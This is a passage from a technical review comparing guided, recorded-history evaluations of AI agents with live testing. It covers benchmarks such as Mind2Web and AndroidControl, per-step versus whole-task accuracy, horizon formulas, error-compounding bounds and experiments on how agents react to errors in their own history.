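Most guided testing of agents uses recorded demonstrations and single-reference scoring. In Mind2Web, which has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, Deng and colleagues gave the model the task, a saved copy of the current page and the recorded earlier actions, and asked for the next action. The pages averaged more than a thousand elements, so a small model first cut each one down to 50 candidates. It left out the right element in 11% to 15% of cases, which lowered the highest guided score the main model could reach.

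The best of the 2023 models was a version of Flan-T5 that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned on other recordings from the same collection. On websites it had seen in training, it got 52.0% of steps right, but it got every step right in only 5.2% of tasks. Whole-task scores were so low at the time that *AgentBench* (2023), a broader set of agent tests, used the step success rate as its main measure for web browsing.

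Zheng and colleagues then ran the same agents on live websites and had people judge whether each attempt succeeded. They used 90 tasks for both kinds of test, though they updated dates and replaced some tasks that no longer worked. The first two columns of numbers below come from the guided test.

| Agent | Every step matches | At most one mismatch | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
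| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, a person finds the element | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct's 3.3% is roughly the share of tasks it would complete by following the recorded route, since the two tests differ only after the first mismatch. It completed 37.8% on the live sites, so in about 34% of the tasks it must have left the recorded route and still reached the goal, either by a valid alternative or by correcting a mistake. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to alternatives, because a task often has several workable plans and the recording contains only one. They also saw GPT-4V notice an invalid phone number and set out to correct it, which earns no credit when steps are scored by matching.

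The guided step scores also put the agents in the wrong order. Flan-T5-XL had a higher step success rate than SeeAct with GPT-4V on all three of the benchmark's test sets, including 53.5% against 40.2% on the set with familiar websites. But on live sites it completed 8 of the 90 tasks, while SeeAct completed 34. Flan-T5-XL had trained on demonstrations by the same group of annotators, so it had probably learned their habits as well as how to use websites, and both raise an agent's score when each step is compared with a single reference.

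Live websites may no longer match the pages saved for a test. Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks in 2025 and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recorded routes. A model can still take the guided test on those tasks, but its score then measures performance on old versions of the websites.

Xue and colleagues therefore built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of them and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, while four other agents completed between 28% and 31%. They didn't run these agents on the recorded version, so we can't tell from their results how well guided scores would have predicted the live ones. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, partly because it explored the sites and rechecked its own work. Scoring it against only the shortest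 route would count many of those steps as mistakes, even though Operator was the most successful agent.

Recorded tests remain popular because live ones are expensive and can be hard to score. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 completed 42.3% of Online-Mind2Web for $171, or 57 cents per task, using the SeeAct software. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% for $1,577 with different software. People are the most reliable judges of live attempts, but they add to the cost. When Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the attempts, Operator's success rate was 71.8%, more than ten points higher than when people judged them. So when a recorded score and a live score disagree, errors in the live score may explain part of the difference.

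### Recorded demonstrations on phones

AndroidControl's annotators operated a real phone and typed a short description of each action before performing it. These descriptions allow two guided tests on the same recordings. In the low-level test, the model receives the description of the current step and only has to carry it out. In the high-level test, it receives the overall goal and must decide what to do. *ScaleTrack* (2025), an agent trained on screen recordings, got 86.6% of steps right in the low-level test and 77.9% in the high-level one.

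Scores with the same name may come from different tests. *ScaleTrack* notes that earlier papers presented the history differently in the high-level test, and that some gave the model the annotators' own descriptions of the earlier steps. Those descriptions include what the annotator was trying to do, which a bare list of taps leaves out. Anyone comparing scores across papers needs to check which history each model received.

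The reference steps also contain errors. *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of AndroidControl's reference steps have a wrong action type or wrong coordinates, and uses a corrected version. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025), a separate attempt to repair the benchmark, found unclear tasks, steps with several valid actions, and incorrect reference steps. If a fifth of the reference steps are wrong, an agent that always acts correctly should score about 80%, but *ScaleTrack* reaches 86.6%. The scoring tolerance may accept some of the wrong coordinates, or the agent may have learned to reproduce recurring errors in the reference steps. In either case, a difference of a few points between two agents near the top is weak evidence that one is better.

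Lu and colleagues proposed semi-online performance (SOP), a measure between guided and live testing. It uses the AndroidControl recordings but keeps the model's own answers and reasoning in the history, and it ends the task at the first step that doesn't match the recording. Their progress score is the average share of a task's steps that the model completes before that point. The table compares the progress score with the guided score on the high-level test and with live success on AndroidWorld, for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that have all three results.

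| Model | Guided step success | SOP progress | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5% | 28.1% | 33.0% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2% | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| UI-S1-7B | 68.2% | 32.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 52.7% | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| OS-Genesis-7B | 44.4% | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 29.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

Lu and colleagues report that SOP predicts live success much better than the guided score, with an R² of 0.934 against 0.470. (R² is the share of the variation in live success that a straight-line fit on the other score explains.) The advantage is smaller among the six models in the table, where R² works out at about 0.77 for SOP progress and 0.53 for the guided score. OS-Genesis-7B has the lowest SOP progress of the six but the third-highest live success. The guided score is further off for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which comes second in the guided test but completes only half as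 many live tasks as UI-S1-7B. AndroidControl and AndroidWorld also contain different tasks, so even an ideal guided score wouldn't predict live success exactly.

Lu and colleagues attribute SOP's better prediction to keeping the model's own history. But SOP also counts steps differently, because steps after the first mismatch earn no credit. UI-S1-7B's guided score is 68.2%. If it got that share of steps right regardless of its history, the earlier formula for the share of steps completed before a first error predicts a score of 32% on a six-step task. Its SOP score was 32.4%. The same calculation gives 18% for Qwen2.5VL-7B, which scored 16.8%. For these two models, the counting rule alone could explain nearly all of the drop from the guided score.

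It can't explain AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which should have reached 33% but got 17.1%. Working from its own history seems to have hurt this model badly. SOP stops at the first mismatch, so every earlier action in that history agrees with the recording, and mistakes can't be the cause. That leaves the wording of the history and the reasoning it contains as possible causes. Stopping at the first mismatch also means that SOP cannot test how an agent copes with its own errors.

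A training experiment in the same study shows that a gain in guided score may bring little improvement in live success. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5VL-7B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, with the correct recorded history supplied at each step. Its guided score rose from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its live success on AndroidWorld rose only from 14.9% to 15.7%, about one more task out of 116.

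### Separating wrong marks from missing errors

Recorded and live scores differ for two reasons. An answer key that contains only one route marks valid alternatives wrong, which lowers the recorded score. The recorded test also restores the correct state after every mistake, which raises the recorded score because errors can't accumulate as they do in a live attempt.

In the SeeAct comparison, marking valid steps wrong clearly affects the result more than restoring the correct state does. The strict whole-task score requires every step to match, so an attempt that needs restoring has already failed, and restoring it can't raise the score. This score can only understate what the agent would achieve, if the answer key is correct and the matching isn't too loose. The step success rate is harder to interpret because both effects change it and it counts steps instead of tasks.

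The size of the marking problem varies with the agent and the benchmark. *ScribeAgent* (2024), a web agent trained on records of people's work, gained an average of 8% in element accuracy and task success on Mind2Web after its developers adjusted for flaws they found in the scoring. Wrong marks can also affect free-running tests, as in the customer-support study described earlier.

Testers can estimate how often valid steps are marked wrong by having people review some of the mismatches. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps in a guided test and 700 match the recording. A reviewer checks 100 of the 300 mismatches and finds that 40 were valid alternatives. About 120 of the 300 were probably valid, so the corrected guided accuracy is 82%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points from the sampling. The reviewer should also check some of the matches, in case a loose tolerance or a wrong reference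 step has caused mistakes to be marked correct.

The tester can then let the same agent run freely and have the reviewer judge its steps by the same standard. If the agent's accuracy on its own path is 72%, having to work from its own earlier steps lowers its accuracy by 10 points. The original recorded score of 70% is close to this 72% only because two errors nearly cancelled. Wrong marks made the score 12 points too low, and supplying correct earlier steps left out the 10-point loss from the agent's own mistakes. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel for the next agent.

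## From per-step accuracy to success on whole tasks

Someone who knows that an agent gets 82% of its steps right will usually want to know how often it finishes a task. For a task with a single reference path of *T* steps, there is an exact relationship between the two. Let *q*_*t* be the chance that the agent gets step *t* right, given that it got every earlier step right. Then

Pr(right at every step) = *q*_1 × *q*_2 × … × *q*_*T*

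Suppose the agent booking a flight has an 80% chance of entering the right date. If it does, it has a 95% chance of choosing the right flight, then 99% for adding the bag and 90% for paying with the voucher. It gets the whole booking right 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 68% of the time. The steps needn't be independent, because each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps were correct. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same chain rule to work out how reliably a model can build on its own earlier results.

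### Estimating the factors from a guided test

A guided test measures these factors only if the supplied history is the one the model would itself have written on its way to the same point. If the model replies with only a number or a move, there is only one correct history, so this condition holds. The condition can fail for agents that write out their reasoning, and it probably did for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the phone agent whose score fell so far once it worked from its own history.

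When the condition holds, the simplest estimate of the product is the share of tasks in which every guided answer was right, because the model answers each step separately and the chance of getting them all right is the product of the per-step chances. This estimate is useless on long tasks, where a fully correct set of answers is too rare. An agent with a 95% chance at each step would get all of a 50-step task right about 8% of the time, but all of a 200-step task only once in about 28,000 attempts. For long tasks, the tester can instead sample several answers at each step, calculate the share that are right, multiply the shares within each task, and average the results over tasks.

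### Why one average accuracy isn't enough

As a shortcut, many people raise the average accuracy *p* over the whole test to the power *T*. This gives the right answer if every step of every task is equally hard, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time in half of its tasks and 80% of the time in the other half. Its average per-step accuracy is 89.5%.

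| Steps in the task | Success, easier half | Success, harder half | Actual average | Predicted by 0.895^*T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.004 |

The shortcut underestimates the success rate here because failures are concentrated in the harder tasks. At 50 steps, the agent fails nearly all of those but still completes most of the easier ones.

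Multiplying the PSACC_k values for each step number doesn't help, because a guided test keeps every task going to the end, so both halves contribute to every value and each one is 0.895. In a free-running test, the harder tasks drop out early. Among attempts still free of errors after ten steps, 89% belong to the easier half, and the chance of getting the eleventh step right is 97%. The agent appears to become more reliable as it works, although its accuracy within any task stays the same.

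Differences in accuracy between the steps of a single task have the opposite effect and make the shortcut's prediction too high, because a product of numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. If nine steps are certain to succeed and the tenth has an even chance, the average accuracy is 0.95 and the shortcut predicts a success rate of 60%, but the true rate is 50%. The shortcut can therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

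### Repaired mistakes and supplied histories

The product of the per-step accuracies gives the chance of making no mistakes, but many tasks allow some. Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong at 5% of its steps, and an agent that is off track has a 50% chance at each step of noticing and recovering. After ten steps, the chance that it is on track is 91%, while the chance that it has made no mistakes is 60%. After a hundred steps, the first figure is still 91%, but the second is 0.6%. If every mistake can be undone, the length of the task has almost no effect on the chance of success. If one mistake in ten is permanent, such as paying for the wrong flight, the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, but roughly at the rate of the permanent mistakes alone.

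An agent's own mistakes may also make it less accurate afterwards, an effect called self-conditioning. In this example, that would lower the chance of getting back on track. But it can't reduce task success below the product, because it doesn't affect an agent that has made no mistakes.

If task success is well below the product of the per-step accuracies, calculated separately for each task from a guided test, the agent's reaction to its own errors can't be the reason. Either the supplied histories made the decisions easier than the agent's own correct histories would have, or one of the two tests scored some answers wrongly.

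### How long a task can an agent complete?

Sinha and colleagues turn the shortcut around and ask how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate *s*. They assume that the agent has the same accuracy *p* at every step, that the steps are independent, and that it never corrects itself, so any error fails the task. Then the chance of completing *H* steps is *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

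*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

At these accuracies, halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length an agent can complete at a given success rate. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks small on a test of single steps, but it raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues therefore warn that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Projecting the horizon from per-step accuracy is also difficult, because telling 99.8% from 99.9% takes thousands of scored steps, and the horizon at 99.9% is twice as long.

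They also asked models to add up as many numbers as possible in a single reply, and found the largest count at which at least 80% of the answers were right. GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Under the formula, those counts correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.990% and 99.948%, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length. These figures are only rough estimates, because the formula assumes no self-correction and a model can recheck its sums within a reply.

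The assumption that accuracy stays constant is also doubtful. When Sinha and colleagues supplied one number per turn and had models answer without reasoning first, all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts, so its average accuracy over those turns was below about 95.5%. An attempt counted as failed from its first mistake. Only correct answers came before that mistake, so the model's own earlier errors can't explain the drop. Part of the reason may be that the first turn is easier, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number, without adding.

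### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Longer software tasks offer another test of the constant-accuracy assumption. The research organisation METR timed people on 170 tasks in programming, security, reasoning and machine learning, then measured how often agents succeeded at tasks of each length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this model, success falls exponentially with task length, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour ones.

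This is the horizon formula with minutes in place of steps, and it predicts how horizons at different success rates compare. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the measurements. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that the agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

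People didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only about 0.4% of the twelve-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the correct value for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that pooling people of different ability could produce the same curve.

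Hamilton (2026) tested the idea by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change with the length of the task. One way to write it is

success at length *t* = 0.5^((*t*/*T*_50)^*k*)

where *T*_50 is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *k* = 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. On 4 February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and gave up the constant rate.

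The failure rate could fall even if an agent doesn't get more reliable as it works. Each attempt in METR's data ends in success or failure, and the curve compares short tasks with long ones rather than tracking individual attempts over time. A mixture of easier and harder tasks produces the same shape even if the failure rate within each task is constant, as in the example where the chance of a right step rose from 89.5% to 97%. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Hamilton notes that length and difficulty are hard to separate in these tasks. A guided test could help because it can compare early and late steps of the same task without the harder tasks dropping out.

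The choice of curve matters most for users who need high reliability. If an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks and has a constant failure rate, it would complete 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes. With *k* = 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. On twenty-hour tasks, however, it would succeed more often with *k* = 0.6 (35% of the time) than with a constant failure rate (25%).

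METR fits a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped when task length is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for another seven. Ord points out that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's gives. We can therefore tell little from the data about how long a task can be if the agent has to complete it almost every time.

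### What a small error rate can cost

Researchers on imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy a teacher's actions, faced the same problem before language model agents existed. They wanted to know how badly an agent could do by itself if it nearly always agreed with the teacher in the states that the teacher reached. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let *ε* be the average chance that the agent disagrees with the teacher in the teacher's states. In a guided test that scores steps by matching, *ε* is 1 minus guided accuracy. Then

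agent's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + *εT*²

The bound follows from a short argument:

1. Let the agent and the teacher start together. They face the same states until the agent first disagrees.
2. The chance that the agent has disagreed by any given step is at most the sum of its chances of disagreeing at each step on the teacher's path. Over the whole task, that sum is *εT*.
3. After the first disagreement, nothing is known about the agent's accuracy, so assume the worst, an extra cost of 1 at each step.
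4. Each of the *T* steps therefore has an expected extra cost of at most *εT*, which makes *εT*² in total.

With *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01, the agent makes one mistake per task on average in a guided test. The bound on its extra cost when it works alone is 0.01 × 100² = 100. This guarantees nothing, because 100 steps can't cost more than 100 anyway. The actual result depends on when the mistakes come and what follows them. All the agents in this table have a guided accuracy of 99%.

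| Agent's behaviour | Expected steps in error, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equal risk at every step, always back on the path at the next step | 1 |
| Equal risk at every step, each mistake reverses later answers until the next mistake | 29 |
| Equal risk at every step, never gets back | 37 |
| Always wrong at the first step, never gets back | 100 |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula by Kääriäinen, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes to show that quadratic growth can occur. The formula applies to a sequence of yes-or-no answers in which each depends on the one before. One mistake makes all the following answers wrong until a second mistake makes them right again.

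The last agent in the table reaches the bound exactly. A tester would notice the problem immediately from the guided scores for each step number, because the score for the first step is zero.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only in proportion to *T*. Suppose the agent makes a mistake and the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Let *u* be the most that this one mistake can add to the total cost. Then

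agent's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + *uεT*

The proof compares a series of runs in which the agent takes the first few steps and the teacher does the rest. Giving the agent one more step changes the result only if the agent disagrees with the teacher at that step, and then it adds at most *u*. Summing over all *T* steps gives the bound. If the teacher can repair any mistake while adding at most 1 to the total, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 1. If the teacher can't repair some mistakes, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again.

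In the second bound, *ε* instead means the error rate in the states that the agent itself reaches. That corresponds to own-path accuracy, which a guided test doesn't measure, so the bound doesn't show that guided accuracy is a safe guide wherever mistakes are repairable. An agent might be wrong at 1% of steps on the teacher's path and 20% on its own, and with *u* = 1 the bound would then be 20. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, addresses the same gap. The agent acts, the teacher states what it would have done in each state the agent reached, and those answers become new training data.

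### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) found that guided error rates predicted success over a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In an earlier benchmark, single models that wrote out the whole solution had failed beyond five or six disks, which need only 31 or 63 moves.

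Meyerson and colleagues first estimated how often various models got a single move wrong. They sampled 10,000 random steps, assumed that every prior step was correct, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. This guided evaluation is easy to run because the prompt gives a fixed strategy that determines the right answer at every step. Error rates hardly changed as the number of disks increased. The model they chose, GPT-4.1-mini, had an error rate on the order of one in a thousand when its answers were of normal length.

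A model with that error rate has no realistic chance of making a million moves in a row without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, therefore puts each move to a vote. It asks the model for the same step again and again until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case, then

Pr(right at every step) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*T*)

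For an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, the formula gives:

| Votes ahead (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | about 10^−456 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The formula also gives the smallest lead that reaches a chosen chance of success. Meyerson and colleagues aimed for at least 95%, which required a lead of *k* = 3, and every move in the full run was correct. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at the same error rate, a puzzle a thousand times longer would need *k* = 4.

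The projection worked largely because each prompt gave the model the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. If the earlier moves are right, this prompt is the same whether a teacher or the system made them, so the guided test measured the per-step accuracies that have to be multiplied to predict success on the whole task. This wouldn't hold for an agent that reads its own long record of earlier work. The prompt also supplied the strategy, so the result shows how reliably a model can carry out a known plan, but is little evidence of how it would do on tasks where it has to find one.

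Voting also needs errors that are mostly independent, since asking again doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. In two runs of GPT-4.1-mini on the 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence of independence. If errors were independent and occurred on one step in a thousand, the expected number of steps that went wrong in both runs would be only 0.01, and the sample could easily have missed a handful of difficult steps among a million.

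The full run did contain some repeated errors. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been one or two such steps at most, but there were many more when they accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. MAKER discards answers that are too long or badly formatted and queries the model again, which removed many of the repeated errors.

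A system can also keep mistakes out of the history by checking each result and retrying when the check rejects it. Liu and colleagues show that allowing more retries makes the system less likely to get stuck but doesn't make the accepted results more reliable. If mistakes are permanent, a 95% chance of succeeding at a 100-step task requires a check that lets through fewer than about one wrong result per 2,000 accepted. With Meyerson and colleagues' voting, by contrast, a larger *k* does reduce wrong decisions, provided that the right answer is the most likely one.

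At step 10,241 of the Hanoi run, the correct answer won after 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was to place disk 2, the smallest on the third peg, on disk 13. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In several answers, the model read the list backwards, took disk 14 to be on top of the third peg, and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers gave two different versions of the resulting position, which split the votes for the wrong move and probably helped the correct one.

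Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest. A random sample of 10,000 steps has less than a 1% chance of including any particular step. If the model had been right only 40% of the time at one step, and had given the same wrong answer the rest of the time, voting with *k* = 3 would have chosen the right move there just 23% of the time. But the model's average accuracy over the million steps would have fallen by less than one part in a million.

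## What a correct history does to the next decision

A guided test shows how often a model is right after correct earlier steps, but not why. Supplying those steps changes several things at once. In the flight booking, replacing 12 July with 12 June has up to five effects:

- The environment is in a good state, because the site now lists June flights and the voucher will work.
- The model no longer sees its own mistake.
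- The model sees an example of correct work, which it can imitate.
- Fewer choices may remain, for instance if only one of the June flights is direct.
- The history may contain the answer to a later decision. The model can copy the date from the search into a later form without going back to the user's request.

A tester's response to a large gap between guided and free-running accuracy would depend on which of these causes it. If the good state causes the gap, catching errors early should improve the agent in real use. If imitation does, a few worked examples in the prompt might help just as much. If the history contains the answers, the guided score overstates what the model can do.

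### Seeing one's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of visible errors with their running-total task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the tester names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total and replies with the new total. The tester provides the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the list of words, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

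Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was the same length in every condition, so length couldn't explain any difference in accuracy.

With an entirely correct history, most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the length of the context, though part of the drop may be because the first turn is easier. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100.

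As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily. Even the largest models, which did well with a long correct history, got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the tendency to continue patterns, which lets models learn from examples in a prompt, also leads them to continue a pattern of errors.

Under the lenient scoring rule described earlier, the wrong totals don't lower the score directly. In principle, a model that corrected the total would lose credit, because its answer would no longer equal the previous total plus the new number. But these models were very unlikely to have re-added a hundred numbers, because they answered without reasoning first, and in that mode the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models failed when they had to add just two numbers in a turn.

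A simple model shows how much this effect could separate guided accuracy from own-path accuracy. Suppose an agent errs at 2% of steps after a correct history, and its error rate rises by *c* percentage points for each percentage point of errors in its history. If *e* is the error rate at which the agent eventually settles, then

*e* = 0.02 + *ce*, so *e* = 0.02 / (1 − *c*)

The agent's guided accuracy is 98% whether *c* is 0.5 or 0.9, but its error rate settles at 4% in the first case and rises towards 20% in the second, getting close only on a very long task.

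### Removing the history, or thinking first

If seeing its earlier errors causes a model to make more, hiding them should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this by keeping only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context, and the model stayed accurate for longer as the window shrank. This supports their explanation, but the shorter context could also account for the improvement. The method also works only because the last total is all the model needs from its history. It would cause problems for an agent that needs older information, such as which flight it chose.

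Asking the models to check their earlier total before each answer worked less well. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step improved at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check.

Thinking mode, in which the models reason before each answer as they learned to do through reinforcement learning, did help in the main experiment. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in their earlier answers, even when all of those answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns.

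They also report that the models' reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. This is slightly puzzling, because a model that ignored every earlier total would have to add up the whole list again. If an earlier total was wrong, the scoring rule would then mark the model's corrected total as a mistake. The stable scores suggest that the models still took the last total from the history, or that the scoring accepted corrected totals.

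Reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough. Gemma3 models were prompted to reason and their earlier reasoning stayed in the history, but they still made more mistakes when that history contained more errors. Many agents also keep their reasoning in the history, so the favourable result for Qwen3 may not apply to them.

Later work also counts against the idea that reasoning solves the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts had errors similar in structure to the old ones. The effect remained even when the model was told that an attempt was wrong or successfully checked it itself. The two results are compatible, however, because a failed attempt gives the model a whole line of reasoning to reuse, while a wrong running total is only a number.

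Models also respond differently to a mistake depending on whose it appears to be. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) presented the same wrong claim either as the model's own or as coming from outside, and models explicitly rejected it more often when it seemed to come from outside. This didn't make their final answers more accurate, because models often work out the right answer without mentioning the error. But a tester who shows a model another agent's mistakes can't assume the model will treat them as its own.

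### Are repeated errors in real tasks the same effect?

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 48% of ALFWorld cases (household tasks described in text), 33% of WebShop cases (a simulated online shop) and 20% of GAIA cases (questions that require tools and research). In one WebShop case, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

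These figures show how often agents repeat their errors, but not how often they do so because they saw them. An agent may repeat a mistake because the same thing is difficult for it each time. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) sampled 24 independent answers to each problem from two small models, on three sets of maths and programming problems. Depending on the model and the set, 40% to 78% of wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem, although the model had never seen that answer. Those tasks differ from ALFWorld and WebShop, but the results show that repetition alone is weak evidence of self-conditioning.

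Past errors can also be useful if the history shows how the agent fixed them. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. The paper's explanation is that experience of recovery helps. But some types of error may be easier to recover from, in which case an agent that recovered from one would probably recover from another of the same type anyway. If experience does help, a guided test removes that benefit along with the errors.

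### When the history and the state disagree

In the running-total task, the total exists only in the conversation, so changing the history also changes the state. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze agents partway through a task, edited either the history or the environment, and had another model continue from that point.

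Their first experiment used 319 moments when an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. It changed only the history and left the wrong value in the grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the task, and the score was the share of the next few unfinished entries that ended up correct. Those entries usually included the wrong one.

| History | Entries correct at the end |
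|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original plus a note giving the mistake and the right value | 65.8% |
| Edited so that the agent appears to have entered the right value | 43.7% |

The last row corresponds to a guided test in which the tester corrects the history but not the state. The model does worse than if the tester had left the error alone, even though the right value is there to copy. One explanation is that the model treats the entry as finished and doesn't return to it. But most of the loss came from other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. A 24-step limit also cut off 71% of the runs. This happened more often after the edited history than after the helpful note, which may have affected the size of the gap.

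The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The agent had just taken an action meant to change data, such as sending an email. Pakhomov and colleagues independently varied whether the history showed the action succeeding or failing and whether the change was actually in the database. The table shows how often the same two models completed the whole task.

| Message in the history | Change missing | Change present |
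|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The models did best when the message matched the database, and whether the change had gone through made little difference. A false report of success lowered scores by 17 points, and a false report of failure lowered them by 10. After a false report of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the work. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, the model added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

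The pattern was clear in six of the eight models tested. The wording of the messages may explain part of it, since the failure message said explicitly that no data had changed, while the success message was an ordinary confirmation. Even so, a tester who corrects a step should check that the history matches the state before asking for the next step, because a mismatch can lower the score as much as a real weakness in the model would.

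### Why accuracy rises during a guided test

Yang and colleagues concluded from the rising accuracy curves in AQA-Bench that even a few correct steps can help a model considerably. But accuracy could also rise because later decisions are easier or come from different cases. The calculations below use the puzzles' rules to show how large these two effects could be, but nobody has measured how much each of the three reasons contributed.

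In number guessing, the range narrows. Take 32,767 numbers, one fewer than in the benchmark's easier mode, and a player who guesses at random among the numbers that the hints still allow. After correct earlier steps, the player's chance of matching binary search is:

| Step | Numbers still possible | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,767 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 15 | 7% |
| 13 | 7 | 14% |
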